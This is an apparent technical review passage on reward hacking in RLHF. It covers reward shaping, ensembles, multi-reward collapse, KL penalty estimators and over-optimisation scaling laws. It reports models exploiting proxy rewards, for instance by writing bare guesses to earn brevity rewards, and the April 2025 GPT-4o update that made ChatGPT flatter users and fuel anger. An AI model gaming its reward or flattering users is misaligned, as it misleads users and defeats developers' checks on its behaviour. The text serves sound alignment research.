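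Normalisation also caps the effect of any one response. A score of 100 has no more effect than a score of 1, which limits the damage from a single absurdly high score but also weakens large penalties for cheating. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) considers a stronger checker that examines only some responses, with each correction enlarged to compensate for those it skips. In a group of four exploits and four honest failures, the average push on the exploits was +0.468 without audits and −0.468 when the checker examined every response. With enlarged corrections on a sample, it was +0.016, so training still slightly favoured the exploits. Applying the enlargement after normalisation, to whole audited groups, avoids this bias.

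### Flattening the top of the scale

Developers can also change the shape of the reward. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the score r with

$$u=\ln\sigma(r-r_{\text{good}})$$

where σ is the logistic function and r_good is the score of a response that counts as good enough. For helpfulness, they set it for each prompt at an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores from the starting model. Well below r_good, u rises point for point with r. Above it, u flattens out and never exceeds zero.

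Suppose one response would beat the good-enough response 99% of the time and another would beat it 99.9% of the time. When β = w, the target policy multiplies the second response's odds relative to the first by about 10 with raw scores and by 1.01 with transformed scores. When β = 0.1 and w = 1, the factors are about 11 billion with raw scores and 1.09 with transformed scores. People would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

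The transformation can create a range of workable β values where none existed. When the exploit in the three-answer example scored 6, no β both made the better answer common and kept the exploit rare. With r_good set to 1, the better answer's score, the transformed rewards are −1.31 for the ordinary answer, −0.69 for the better answer and −0.007 for the exploit. The exploit's lead over the ordinary answer is now 2.1 times the better answer's lead, down from six times. With the same thresholds as before, any β between 0.46 and 1.03 works, and even an infinite raw score for the exploit would barely raise the lower limit. However, the exploit still has the highest reward, so it dominates if β is small enough.

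The result depends heavily on the value of r_good. If it were 6, the curve would be nearly straight over the relevant scores, the exploit's lead would be 5.3 times the better answer's lead, and the band would disappear. If r_good is too low, the reward flattens before the policy has learned much.

In Wang's experiments, which trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful or harmless, transformed rewards beat raw ones at every KL divergence. Models trained on transformed rewards also relied less on two known shortcuts, writing answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. Using the log-sigmoid without r_good hurt performance. The team needed smaller KL coefficients to reach the same divergence, because a model gains little from moving further once the reward flattens. Developers who change the shape of the reward therefore have to retune β.

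Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested a version that keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), applies the logistic function itself to the difference between the policy's score and the score of a reference response. They trained a model with two billion parameters using PPO and had another language model compare its answers with the starting model's. The win rates below adjust for answer length:

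| Treatment of the reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Subtract running mean, divide by running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clip to one standard deviation either side of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Average the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Rescale by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping also bounds the reward, so a bound alone is not sufficient. The log-sigmoid prevented a complete failure, but the model still ended slightly below its starting point, a worse result than Wang's team reported.

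The comparison used a KL coefficient of only 0.005. In a separate test without PAR, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, and so did lowering the ceiling on the reward. Some of PAR's advantage might therefore disappear at a better-chosen coefficient. Fu's team found that PAR improved the best checkpoint of a run only a little. Its main benefit was keeping quality high for longer, which made the exact stopping point less important. PAR helped less with GRPO, and the team suggests that much of its benefit comes from stabilising the extra network that PPO trains to predict reward.

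### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Flattening the scale reduces the reward available from an exploit, but it doesn't identify which high scores are wrong. An *ensemble* of reward models can help with that. If developers train the models from different random starting points, their scores should be similar on familiar responses and may differ widely on unfamiliar ones. A *pessimistic* score is the lowest of the models' scores, or their average minus a multiple of their spread.

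Suppose three reward models score the better answer 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, and score the exploit 3, 1.5 and 0. Averaging gives the exploit 1.5, which still beats the better answer's 1.0. Taking the minimum gives the exploit 0 and the better answer 0.9. A pessimistic score can therefore discourage one kind of response without increasing the penalty on every other change to the policy, as a higher β would.

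The 60.7% in the table comes from WARM, an alternative to an ensemble that takes less compute to run. Fu and colleagues trained five reward models with different random seeds and learning rates, then averaged their weights to make one model. This raised the score from 0.1% with a single reward model, without using pessimism. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the policy trained with the averaged model scored 4.73 out of 10, compared with 1.93 with a single reward model and 4.56 before reinforcement learning.

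Neither averaging nor pessimism corrects an error that all the reward models share. If the human comparisons favour long answers, every model trained on them is likely to do the same, and their agreement will make the inflated scores look reliable. Fu et al. cite earlier work that found ensembles reduce over-optimisation but do not remove shared errors.

### When several rewards are added together

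Developers often want several things at once, such as correct answers that are also short. They usually multiply each reward by its own weight and add the results. Under group normalisation, only the ratios between these weights matter, and even those can lose their effect.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They used one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. With the correctness reward alone, the model solved 48% of test problems in at least one of four attempts. With the two rewards added with equal weight, it learned to write only a guess, averaging nine tokens per response, and solved 14%, about the same as before training.

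A short guess always earns the brevity reward, but a full solution earns the correctness reward only when it is right. If a full solution is right with probability ρ and no response earns both rewards, simple reward maximisation favours full solutions only when the brevity weight is less than ρ times the correctness weight. At equal weights, the guess has the higher expected reward unless the policy solves the problem every time.

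Group normalisation can cancel the effect of a small reward weight. Suppose correctness has weight 0.9 and brevity 0.1. If no response in a group of four is correct and two are short, the rewards are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1. Normalising them gives −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as if brevity had full weight. Li's team calculated the effect for groups of eight at ρ = 0.3. If full solutions were common at the start, the brevity weight had to stay below 0.21 of the correctness weight. If short guesses were common, even a thousandth of the correctness weight was too high. These calculations leave out the KL penalty.

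The same weights can also work for one model and fail for another. In a second experiment, a faulty grader rewarded negative final answers. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a four-billion-parameter model still solved 62% of problems, but the smaller model fell to 4% and almost always gave negative answers. Dropping the division by the standard deviation did not prevent the collapse at equal weights, so normalisation was not the only cause.

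*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which preserves distinctions that GRPO loses. In a group of two responses, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the second response satisfied both criteria in the latter case. Separate normalisation gives that response twice the advantage it would get for satisfying one. In tool-calling tests, this method raised correct formatting from 76% to 81% in a small model. Li's team, however, found that a similar method collapsed in much the same way as a plain sum. Different length limits may explain part of the disagreement. Liu's mathematics experiments allowed 4,000 tokens, enough for many full solutions, while Li's allowed 200.

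Both teams got better results by rewarding brevity, the easier behaviour, only when the response was also correct. Li's reward is 1 for a correct short answer, 0.5 for a correct long one and 0 for a wrong one. With it, the larger model solved 58% of problems, compared with 63% under the correctness reward alone, and its responses were 44% shorter. In Liu's experiments, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often a seven-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. With separate normalisation, making the length reward conditional on correctness raised the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of responses over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

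The log-sigmoid is another way to require several qualities together. Suppose response A beats a good-enough response 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, and response B beats it 45% and 99% of the time, respectively. Their raw scores have the same total, so B's excellent harmlessness fully makes up for its mediocre helpfulness. If the transformed scores are summed instead, with β = w, the target policy favours A over B by a factor of 1.8. Wang and colleagues interpret the transformed sum as the log-probability that a response is good in every respect, assuming that people judge each quality independently.

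### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI changed the mix of rewards in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The change led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the rollout on April 25, 2025 and began to reverse it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update that made the model more sycophantic added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. The company's early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour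 agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

Adding a new reward signal can weaken an existing one even if developers leave the existing signal's weight unchanged. Suppose a primary reward has a standard deviation of 1 within a group, and developers add an uncorrelated reward with the same spread. The total has a standard deviation of 1.41, so after normalisation the primary reward contributes only 71% as much as before. OpenAI does not say whether it combines signals this way. It gives no weights or KL coefficient, and it reports no test of the feedback signal on its own.

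Before launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not testing specifically for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch evaluation that tracked it. The company released the update because of the positive results and later called that the wrong decision. User approval was a weak check because user ratings had also been part of the training reward.

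*gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* goes further than OpenAI's own account, arguing that the update greatly worsened an existing problem in which ChatGPT reinforced some users' delusions. It relies on press reports and anecdotes, and its author wants to know how often this happens. OpenAI acknowledges that sycophancy can raise mental-health concerns but gives no estimate of harm from the update. Willison (2025), who had found the company's first statement thin, welcomed the longer explanation and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

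## How the penalty is computed, and why equal coefficients can differ in strength

Training programs estimate the KL divergence in several ways and use the estimate at different points in training, so two recipes with β = 0.05 may restrain the policy by very different amounts. With one of these combinations, the penalty does not restrain the policy on average, whatever the value of β.

### One response, token by token

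With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰ possible responses of just four tokens, which is too many to compute the KL divergence exactly. Training code instead estimates it from the responses already sampled for training. Lambert's example code looks up the log-probability of each sampled token under the model being trained and the reference model, subtracts one from the other and sums the differences.

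For a response of four tokens, the computation might look like this. The last three columns are different estimates of the same divergence.

| Token | Policy | Reference | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Sum | | | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.93 |

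The whole response has a probability of 0.054 under the policy and 0.018 under the reference policy, a ratio of 3. The logarithm of 3 is 1.10, which is the sum of the k1 column. Averaging this sum over many sampled responses gives the KL divergence.

The three estimates come from Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. Writing δ for the reference probability divided by the policy probability, they are

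$$k_1=-\ln\delta,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln\delta)^2,\qquad k_3=\delta-1-\ln\delta$$

For the first token, δ is 0.5, so k1 is 0.69, k2 is 0.69²/2 = 0.24, and k3 is 0.5 − 1 + 0.69 = 0.19.

k1 is correct on average, but its individual values vary widely and many are negative, although the divergence itself never is. k2 is never negative and varies less, but its average is slightly off. k3 adds δ − 1 to k1. This term averages zero over samples from the policy, so k3 is also correct on average, and it is never negative. Schulman tested all three on a pair of normal distributions with a true divergence of 0.005. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. At a true divergence of 0.5, k2 was 25% too high on average, and k3 looked best.

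That ranking can fail when the policy is much narrower than the reference policy. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled from a bell curve one-fifth as wide as the reference curve. The true divergence was 1.13. In four trials of 10,000 samples each, k1 averaged 1.13 every time, while k3 averaged between 0.66 and 0.98. In such cases k3 depends on rare samples with enormous values, and most trials contain too few of them. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the policy, so a logged k3 curve may understate how far the policy has moved from the reference.

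Some programs alter the estimate further. AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for RLHF research, sets negative values to zero. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes this as accepting bias in exchange for lower variance. In the example, setting each negative token value to zero would raise the k1 sum from 1.10 to 1.79. A Rao–Blackwellized estimator reduces variance in a more principled way, by replacing part of the sampling with an exact average. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes one for language models.

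### In the reward or in the loss

Schulman was writing about how to measure a divergence. A penalty also has to move the policy in the right direction, which an accurate measurement does not guarantee.

Programs apply the penalty in one of two places. PPO-style RLHF usually subtracts β·k1 from the reward. GRPO as DeepSeekMath introduced it adds β·k3 to the *loss*, the quantity that the optimiser minimises. To compare them, we need the gradient of the KL divergence, meaning the direction in which a change to the policy's weights raises it fastest. For a single choice y, such as one token,

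$$\nabla\mathrm{KL}=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)\right]$$

The "+1" drops out because probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. For the same reason, ∇ln π(y) on its own averages to zero over samples from the policy.

When the penalty is part of the reward, the program treats k1 as a constant. The update multiplies ∇ln π(y) by the reward minus β·k1. Because k1 is exactly the logarithm in the formula, the penalty has the intended gradient.

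With the penalty in the loss, the program differentiates the estimate itself. It takes the samples as given and ignores the fact that changing the policy also changes which samples it would draw. The three estimates then have these gradients:

$$\nabla k_1=\nabla\ln\pi,\qquad \nabla k_2=\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla\ln\pi,\qquad \nabla k_3=\left(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\right)\nabla\ln\pi$$

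The gradient of k1 does not contain the reference policy and averages to zero, so using k1 in the loss adds noise without keeping the policy near the reference. k2 gives the intended gradient on average, even though it is a biased estimate of the KL. The gradient of k3 is (1 − π_ref/π)∇ln π. Its first term averages to zero and its second to −Σ π_ref ∇ln π, which is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence with the two policies swapped, which many papers call the forward KL.

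The multiplier of ∇ln π shows how hard each penalty pulls on a sampled token, before multiplying by β:

| Policy probability ÷ reference probability | k1 in reward, or k2 in loss | k3 in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −9 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | −999 |

The two columns nearly agree when the policy gives a token about the same probability as the reference policy does. When the policy's probability is far higher, the pull from k3 levels off at 1, so a token that has become a thousand times more likely is pulled back hardly more strongly than one that has become ten times more likely. When the policy's probability is far lower, the pull from k3 is huge, but the policy rarely samples such tokens.

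The levelling-off matters most for rare exploits. With a forward-KL penalty, the policy that maximises the objective is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-w\,r(y)}$$

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can apply this to the earlier three-answer example, treating each answer as a single token:

| Penalty | Ordinary | Better | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
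| k1 in reward or k2 in loss, β = 1.2 | 78.9% | 20.0% | 1.1% |
| k3 in loss, β = 1.2 | 36.0% | 5.9% | 58.1% |
| k3 in loss, β = 3.13 | 85.4% | 13.5% | 1.1% |

At the same coefficient, the exploit is rare under the intended penalty but dominant with k3 in the loss. Raising β to 3.13 makes the exploit rare again, but the better answer is then less common than under the intended penalty. With k3 in the loss, no β meets the thresholds used earlier, which were at most one exploit and at least ten better answers for every 50 ordinary ones. The gap may be much smaller in practice, because real responses have many tokens and real runs stop before the optimum, but there is still no conversion factor between the two kinds of β.

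k3 fails differently when a program puts it in the reward. The third token in the example is half as likely under the policy as under the reference policy. Its k1 is −0.69, so subtracting k1 gives the policy a bonus for producing the token, which helps to restore it. Its k3 is +0.31, so subtracting k3 penalises a token that the policy already produces too seldom. As the token becomes rarer, its penalty grows. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that the average gradient here is the intended one minus the forward-KL gradient, so part of the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference. They also show that putting the same estimate in both places, reward and loss, gives the right gradient for k1 and k3 alike.

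### Tokens and response length

Each token in a response affects which later tokens the policy is likely to produce. When the penalty is in the reward, a program can account for this by setting each token's multiplier to the sum of its own k1 and the k1 values of all later tokens. In the four-token example, the multipliers are then 1.10, 0.41, 0.41 and 1.10. With k2 in the loss, each token's multiplier is only its own k1, which gives 0.69, 0, −0.69 and 1.10. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* calls the token-by-token version a partial gradient, because it leaves out effects on later tokens. If an ordinary opening word leads into an exploit, the partial gradient penalises the strange text but not the opening word.

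This also limits a result from Liu's team, who prove that k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward have the same gradient. Their proof treats the whole response as one choice, so it does not apply exactly to programs that compute k2 separately for each token.

Programs also differ in whether they sum or average over tokens. If a program averages the k1 column before subtracting the penalty from the reward, the penalty in the example falls from 1.10β to 0.27β. For a response of 200 tokens, β = 0.05 applied to the sum gives the same penalty as β = 10 applied to the average.

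Summing the penalty over tokens encourages short answers. Suppose that the policy differs from the reference policy by 0.01 nats per token and β = 0.05. A response of 100 tokens then loses 0.05 points of reward and one of 1,000 tokens loses 0.5, which is half the reward for a correct answer in many recipes. Averaging over tokens removes this pressure, but the policy can then reduce the penalty by padding its answers. If a response has four tokens, adding four more on which the two models agree would halve the average.

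Shah's team divides the whole loss by the number of tokens in the batch, which scales the reward and penalty terms equally and so leaves their balance unchanged. The balance shifts only if a program divides one term and not the other. Liu's team adds that the sum should cover only the tokens that the policy generated, not the prompt or padding.

### Samples from an older policy

The gradients above are derived for samples from the current policy. But programs often make several updates on one batch, or generate responses with a copy of the policy that is a few updates old. The samples then contain too few of the tokens that the policy has recently learned to favour, which are where the penalty is most needed.

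*Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each sample by its current probability divided by its probability when the program drew it. A token whose probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.5 counts double. PPO already multiplies the reward by this ratio (and clips it), so a penalty inside the reward gets the correction automatically. A penalty in the loss needs a separate correction, which Liu's team reports that implementations commonly leave out. k3 has a further problem on old samples, because its δ − 1 term no longer averages zero. According to PyTorch's documentation, its k3 function no longer estimates either KL divergence on tokens from any other source.

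Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, ask which weights give each variant the exact gradient on old samples. According to Shah and colleagues' summary, a program can get the exact gradient for single tokens by multiplying k1 or k3 by the importance ratio and putting the product in the loss. The ratio depends on the policy, so differentiating it supplies the missing part of the gradient. Whole responses are harder because their weight is the product of all the token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more probable, that weight is about 21,000. Programs therefore use token-level weights, and none of the four common arrangements (k1 or k3, in the reward or in the loss) then gives the exact gradient for the whole response.

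### What the comparisons found

Liu and colleagues trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO, β = 0.5 and fresh samples for every update. With k1 in the loss, the training curves almost matched those of a run with no penalty, as expected from the zero average. With seven billion parameters, k1 in the loss did some harm. Late in training, the policy suddenly moved further from the reference policy than it did without a penalty.

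The same team compared k2 and k3 in the loss at equal β. k2 kept the policy closer to the reference policy at both model sizes, and its rewards varied less. In the larger model, k3 sometimes reached higher reward and accuracy in the early and middle parts of training. The team counts the results in favour of k2, but they would look much the same if k3 simply applied a weaker penalty at the same β. Researchers would need to tune β for each estimator to separate its quality from its strength.

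Shah and colleagues compared all four arrangements of k1 and k3. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with automatic checking, at coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1:

| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Stable | Unstable in some runs, including three of four with Llama |
| k3 | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Stable |

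Of the two stable arrangements, k1 in the reward gave better test results than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvement for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. In a shorter test at β = 0.1, three arrangements with the correct gradient (k1 in the reward only, k1 in both the reward and the loss, and k3 in both) beat k3 in the loss only.

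The collapses with k3 in the reward are strong evidence, since they happened in both models at every coefficient. The ranking of the two stable arrangements is less certain because lower coefficients gave better scores in both, so part of the gap could reflect strength rather than direction. The team also measured entropy and forward KL during training. Both policies behaved roughly as the theory suggests, with lower forward KL under k3 in the loss, but the team concluded that these measurements did not explain the difference in scores. The entropy results conflict with Liu's. Entropy was lower with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, whereas Liu's team found it slightly higher with k2 than with k3.

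A correct penalty does not always beat no penalty. When Shah's team trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a KL term did best. The penalty was more useful when samples came from much older policies. On an arithmetic puzzle with β = 0.005, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable, while training without a penalty was unstable.

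### Comparing coefficients between recipes

The same KL coefficient, 0.05, may not restrain the model equally in two current training libraries, because they apply it differently. Lambert notes that open-instruct applies a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402* also suggests starting at 0.05, but its library adds the penalty to each token's advantage, as 0.05 times the difference between the average KL and that token's KL. The library also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

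To make a coefficient comparable, a recipe has to state:

- the reference policy, and whether it changes during training;
- the estimate, including any clamping of negative values;
- whether the penalty is in the reward, the loss or both;
- whether the program sums or averages over tokens, and whether a token answers for later ones;
- the weights for samples from older policies;
- the scale of the reward, and whether normalisation comes before or after the penalty.

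Liu's team recommends subtracting the penalty before normalising, so that the division leaves the balance between reward and penalty unchanged.

The strength of the penalty is hard to predict even from all of these settings, so the recipe should also include the KL divergence that the run reached. The easiest figure to compare across runs is the average k1 sum per response, in nats, on fresh samples from the final policy, together with the average response length. Length matters because ten nats is 0.5 nats per token over 20 tokens but 0.01 over 1,000.

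## What too little restraint does: measurements of over-optimisation

A run's KL divergence shows how far the policy has moved, but not whether it has improved. To find out, researchers must measure the true reward at many points during training. When the true reward is human judgement, each point needs a large batch of new comparisons. Researchers had therefore often seen *over-optimisation*, the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises but the true reward falls, but had rarely measured it carefully.

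### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labelling by using a reward model in place of people. This *gold* reward model had six billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions. The researchers treated its score as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

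Policies with 1.2 billion parameters then optimised a proxy through PPO or best-of-n sampling, while the gold model scored the same responses. The KL coefficient was zero in all but one experiment, so only PPO's clipping and the length of the run limited how far a policy moved from its starting point.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 1,000 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The gold score on this prompt recovered when the proxy chose from even more samples. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the pattern becomes smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

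The experiment can detect only the errors a proxy makes relative to the gold model. It misses any gap between the gold model and what people want. In *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a forum summary of the work, leogao guesses that most of the difficulty of specifying what an AI system should do lies in that gap.

The choice of gold model also matters. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses two gold models from the same series, built on different base models. The two gold models agreed on 91.4% of 444 test pairs, so about one label in twelve depended on which one was used. Two language models from an unrelated family agreed with the gold reward on 85.4% and 86.4% of the pairs.

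Lambert's textbook describes a cheaper check using human data, an experiment that split a preference dataset in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. The policy was optimised against one model's score and tested with the other model. As with ensembles, this test can't reveal an error that both models share.

### The shape of the curve

Gao's team plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Writing R for the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, they fitted these curves:

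$$R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. A larger a makes the early gain faster, and a larger b makes the proxy's errors cancel the gain sooner.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1. For best-of-n, it is a − 2bd, which is zero when d = a/(2b). Putting these values back into the curves gives the rest of the table:

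| | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | exp(a/b − 1) | a/(2b) |
| Gain at the peak | b·exp(a/b − 1) | a²/(4b) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 7.4 times the KL at the peak | 4 times the KL at the peak |
| Share of the peak gain at half the peak's KL | 95% | 91% |
| Share of the peak gain at twice the peak's KL | 92% | 83% |

Both curves are flat near the top, and stopping at half the ideal KL costs less than going to twice the ideal.

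The position of the reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to b. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 1/3, the peak is at 55 nats. If b were 10% smaller, it would be at 106 nats. A small error in the fit can therefore misplace the peak by about a factor of two. But the curve is so flat near the peak that a developer who stopped at 55 nats when the peak was at 106 would still get about 96% of the possible gain.

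The best-of-n curve is better supported than the reinforcement learning curve. The researchers chose its form from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning curve after trying several others, and it can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Neither form fitted the proxy scores well.

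Larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of the coefficient *a* fitted every proxy size, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxies grew, so the gold reward peaked higher and at a larger KL. A policy with six billion parameters started from a higher gold reward and gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

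More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. The average loss, which is 0.693 for random guessing, was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

For the true reward to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the responses on which the proxy was trained. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which was true in its training data but is false of the much longer answers the policy later writes. Random noise alone would not make the true reward fall. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent noise, both following bell curves with equal variance, each additional point of proxy reward would still bring half a point of true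 reward on average.

Gao's team suggests that *a* reflects the noise and *b* reflects the errors on unfamiliar responses. A commenter on the forum summary doubted that the two effects can be separated so cleanly, and leogao agreed that only part of the noise effect is clearly separate.

If unfamiliar responses cause the fall, new labels on the policy's current responses should delay it. The fitted curve gives an estimate. Suppose that developers divide a run into k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and retrain the proxy before each round. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

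$$R=d\,(a-b\ln d+b\ln k)$$

At the distance where the gain from a single round would peak, k rounds should multiply that gain by 1 + ln k, or about 2.4 for four rounds. Gao's team did not test this prediction and expects it to fail when the rounds become very short.

The true reward doesn't always rise before over-optimisation begins. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning with a proxy reward based on surface features of the text. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Stopping that run earlier would not have helped much, because the true reward had made no early gain.

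### Why a nat means different things for different methods

Gao's PPO runs used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update starts from the policy produced by the previous one. Without a penalty, PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps would about quadruple the KL.

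Part of that movement may be unrelated to the reward. Suppose the starting policy ends half its answers with "I hope this helps", and training happens to make every answer end that way. This adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence and may leave both proxy and true reward unchanged. Ten independent habits of this kind add 6.9 nats, about as much as picking the best of 2,800 samples. A targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding fewer nats.

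This also explains an apparent conflict with the three-answer example, in which the optimal policy exploited the proxy much more than best-of-16 did at the same KL. All of the optimal policy's KL goes towards raising the proxy reward, which was not true of PPO in Gao's experiments. The comparison with best-of-16 is also inexact because the formula for best-of-n gives only an upper bound on its KL, as *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also finds.

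Best-of-n and PPO looked more alike when Gao's team plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward. PPO at first needed a larger rise in the proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher. A KL limit of 10 nats that works for best-of-n may therefore be much too tight for PPO, and a limit that suits one PPO recipe may not suit another.

### Whether a penalty does more than early stopping

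In their one experiment with a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size at several penalty coefficients. With higher coefficients, the KL divergence stopped rising sooner, but the gold reward at any given KL was about the same with or without a penalty. The penalty's effect on the gold reward therefore resembled stopping the run early.

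At the same KL, penalised runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones. This fits the theory, because the penalised objective favours the policy with the most proxy reward for its KL. In this experiment, the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. The team therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training run.

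A commenter on the forum objected to the higher proxy scores, arguing that if two runs reach the same KL and gold reward but different proxy rewards, they have produced different policies that the gold model happens to score equally. The commenter added that this equivalence should break down as the proxy improves, because a proxy that nearly matches the gold model can't give a higher score without the gold score rising too.

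leogao had no firm explanation, but guessed that penalised runs take many more steps to reach the same KL and that the extra steps do something odd. Some other hyperparameters had not produced the result, though it had appeared again in other environments. Another commenter asked whether the team had quantified the equivalence. The reply was that the gold curves overlapped on the plot, and that the team was less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper.

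The finding does not show that KL restraint is useless, though it is sometimes read that way. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that stopping at a KL threshold is an implicit form of KL regularisation. The experiment compared two ways of limiting how far the policy moved, and in both the gold reward fell if it moved too far. Contrary to what Gao's team measured, Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL, though it takes more training steps.

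Later experiments give the penalty more credit. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions, using early stopping in every run and searching for the best KL coefficient at each size. GPT-4.1 Nano, which had also supplied the preference labels, compared the results with reference answers:

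| Policy size | Win rate before reinforcement learning | Without a penalty | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The penalty helped even with early stopping, which suggests that it is more than a substitute for early stopping. The comparison isn't decisive, because the team stopped runs based on their win rate during training rather than at matched KL divergences, so some of the gap could come from stopping the unpenalised runs at a poor moment.

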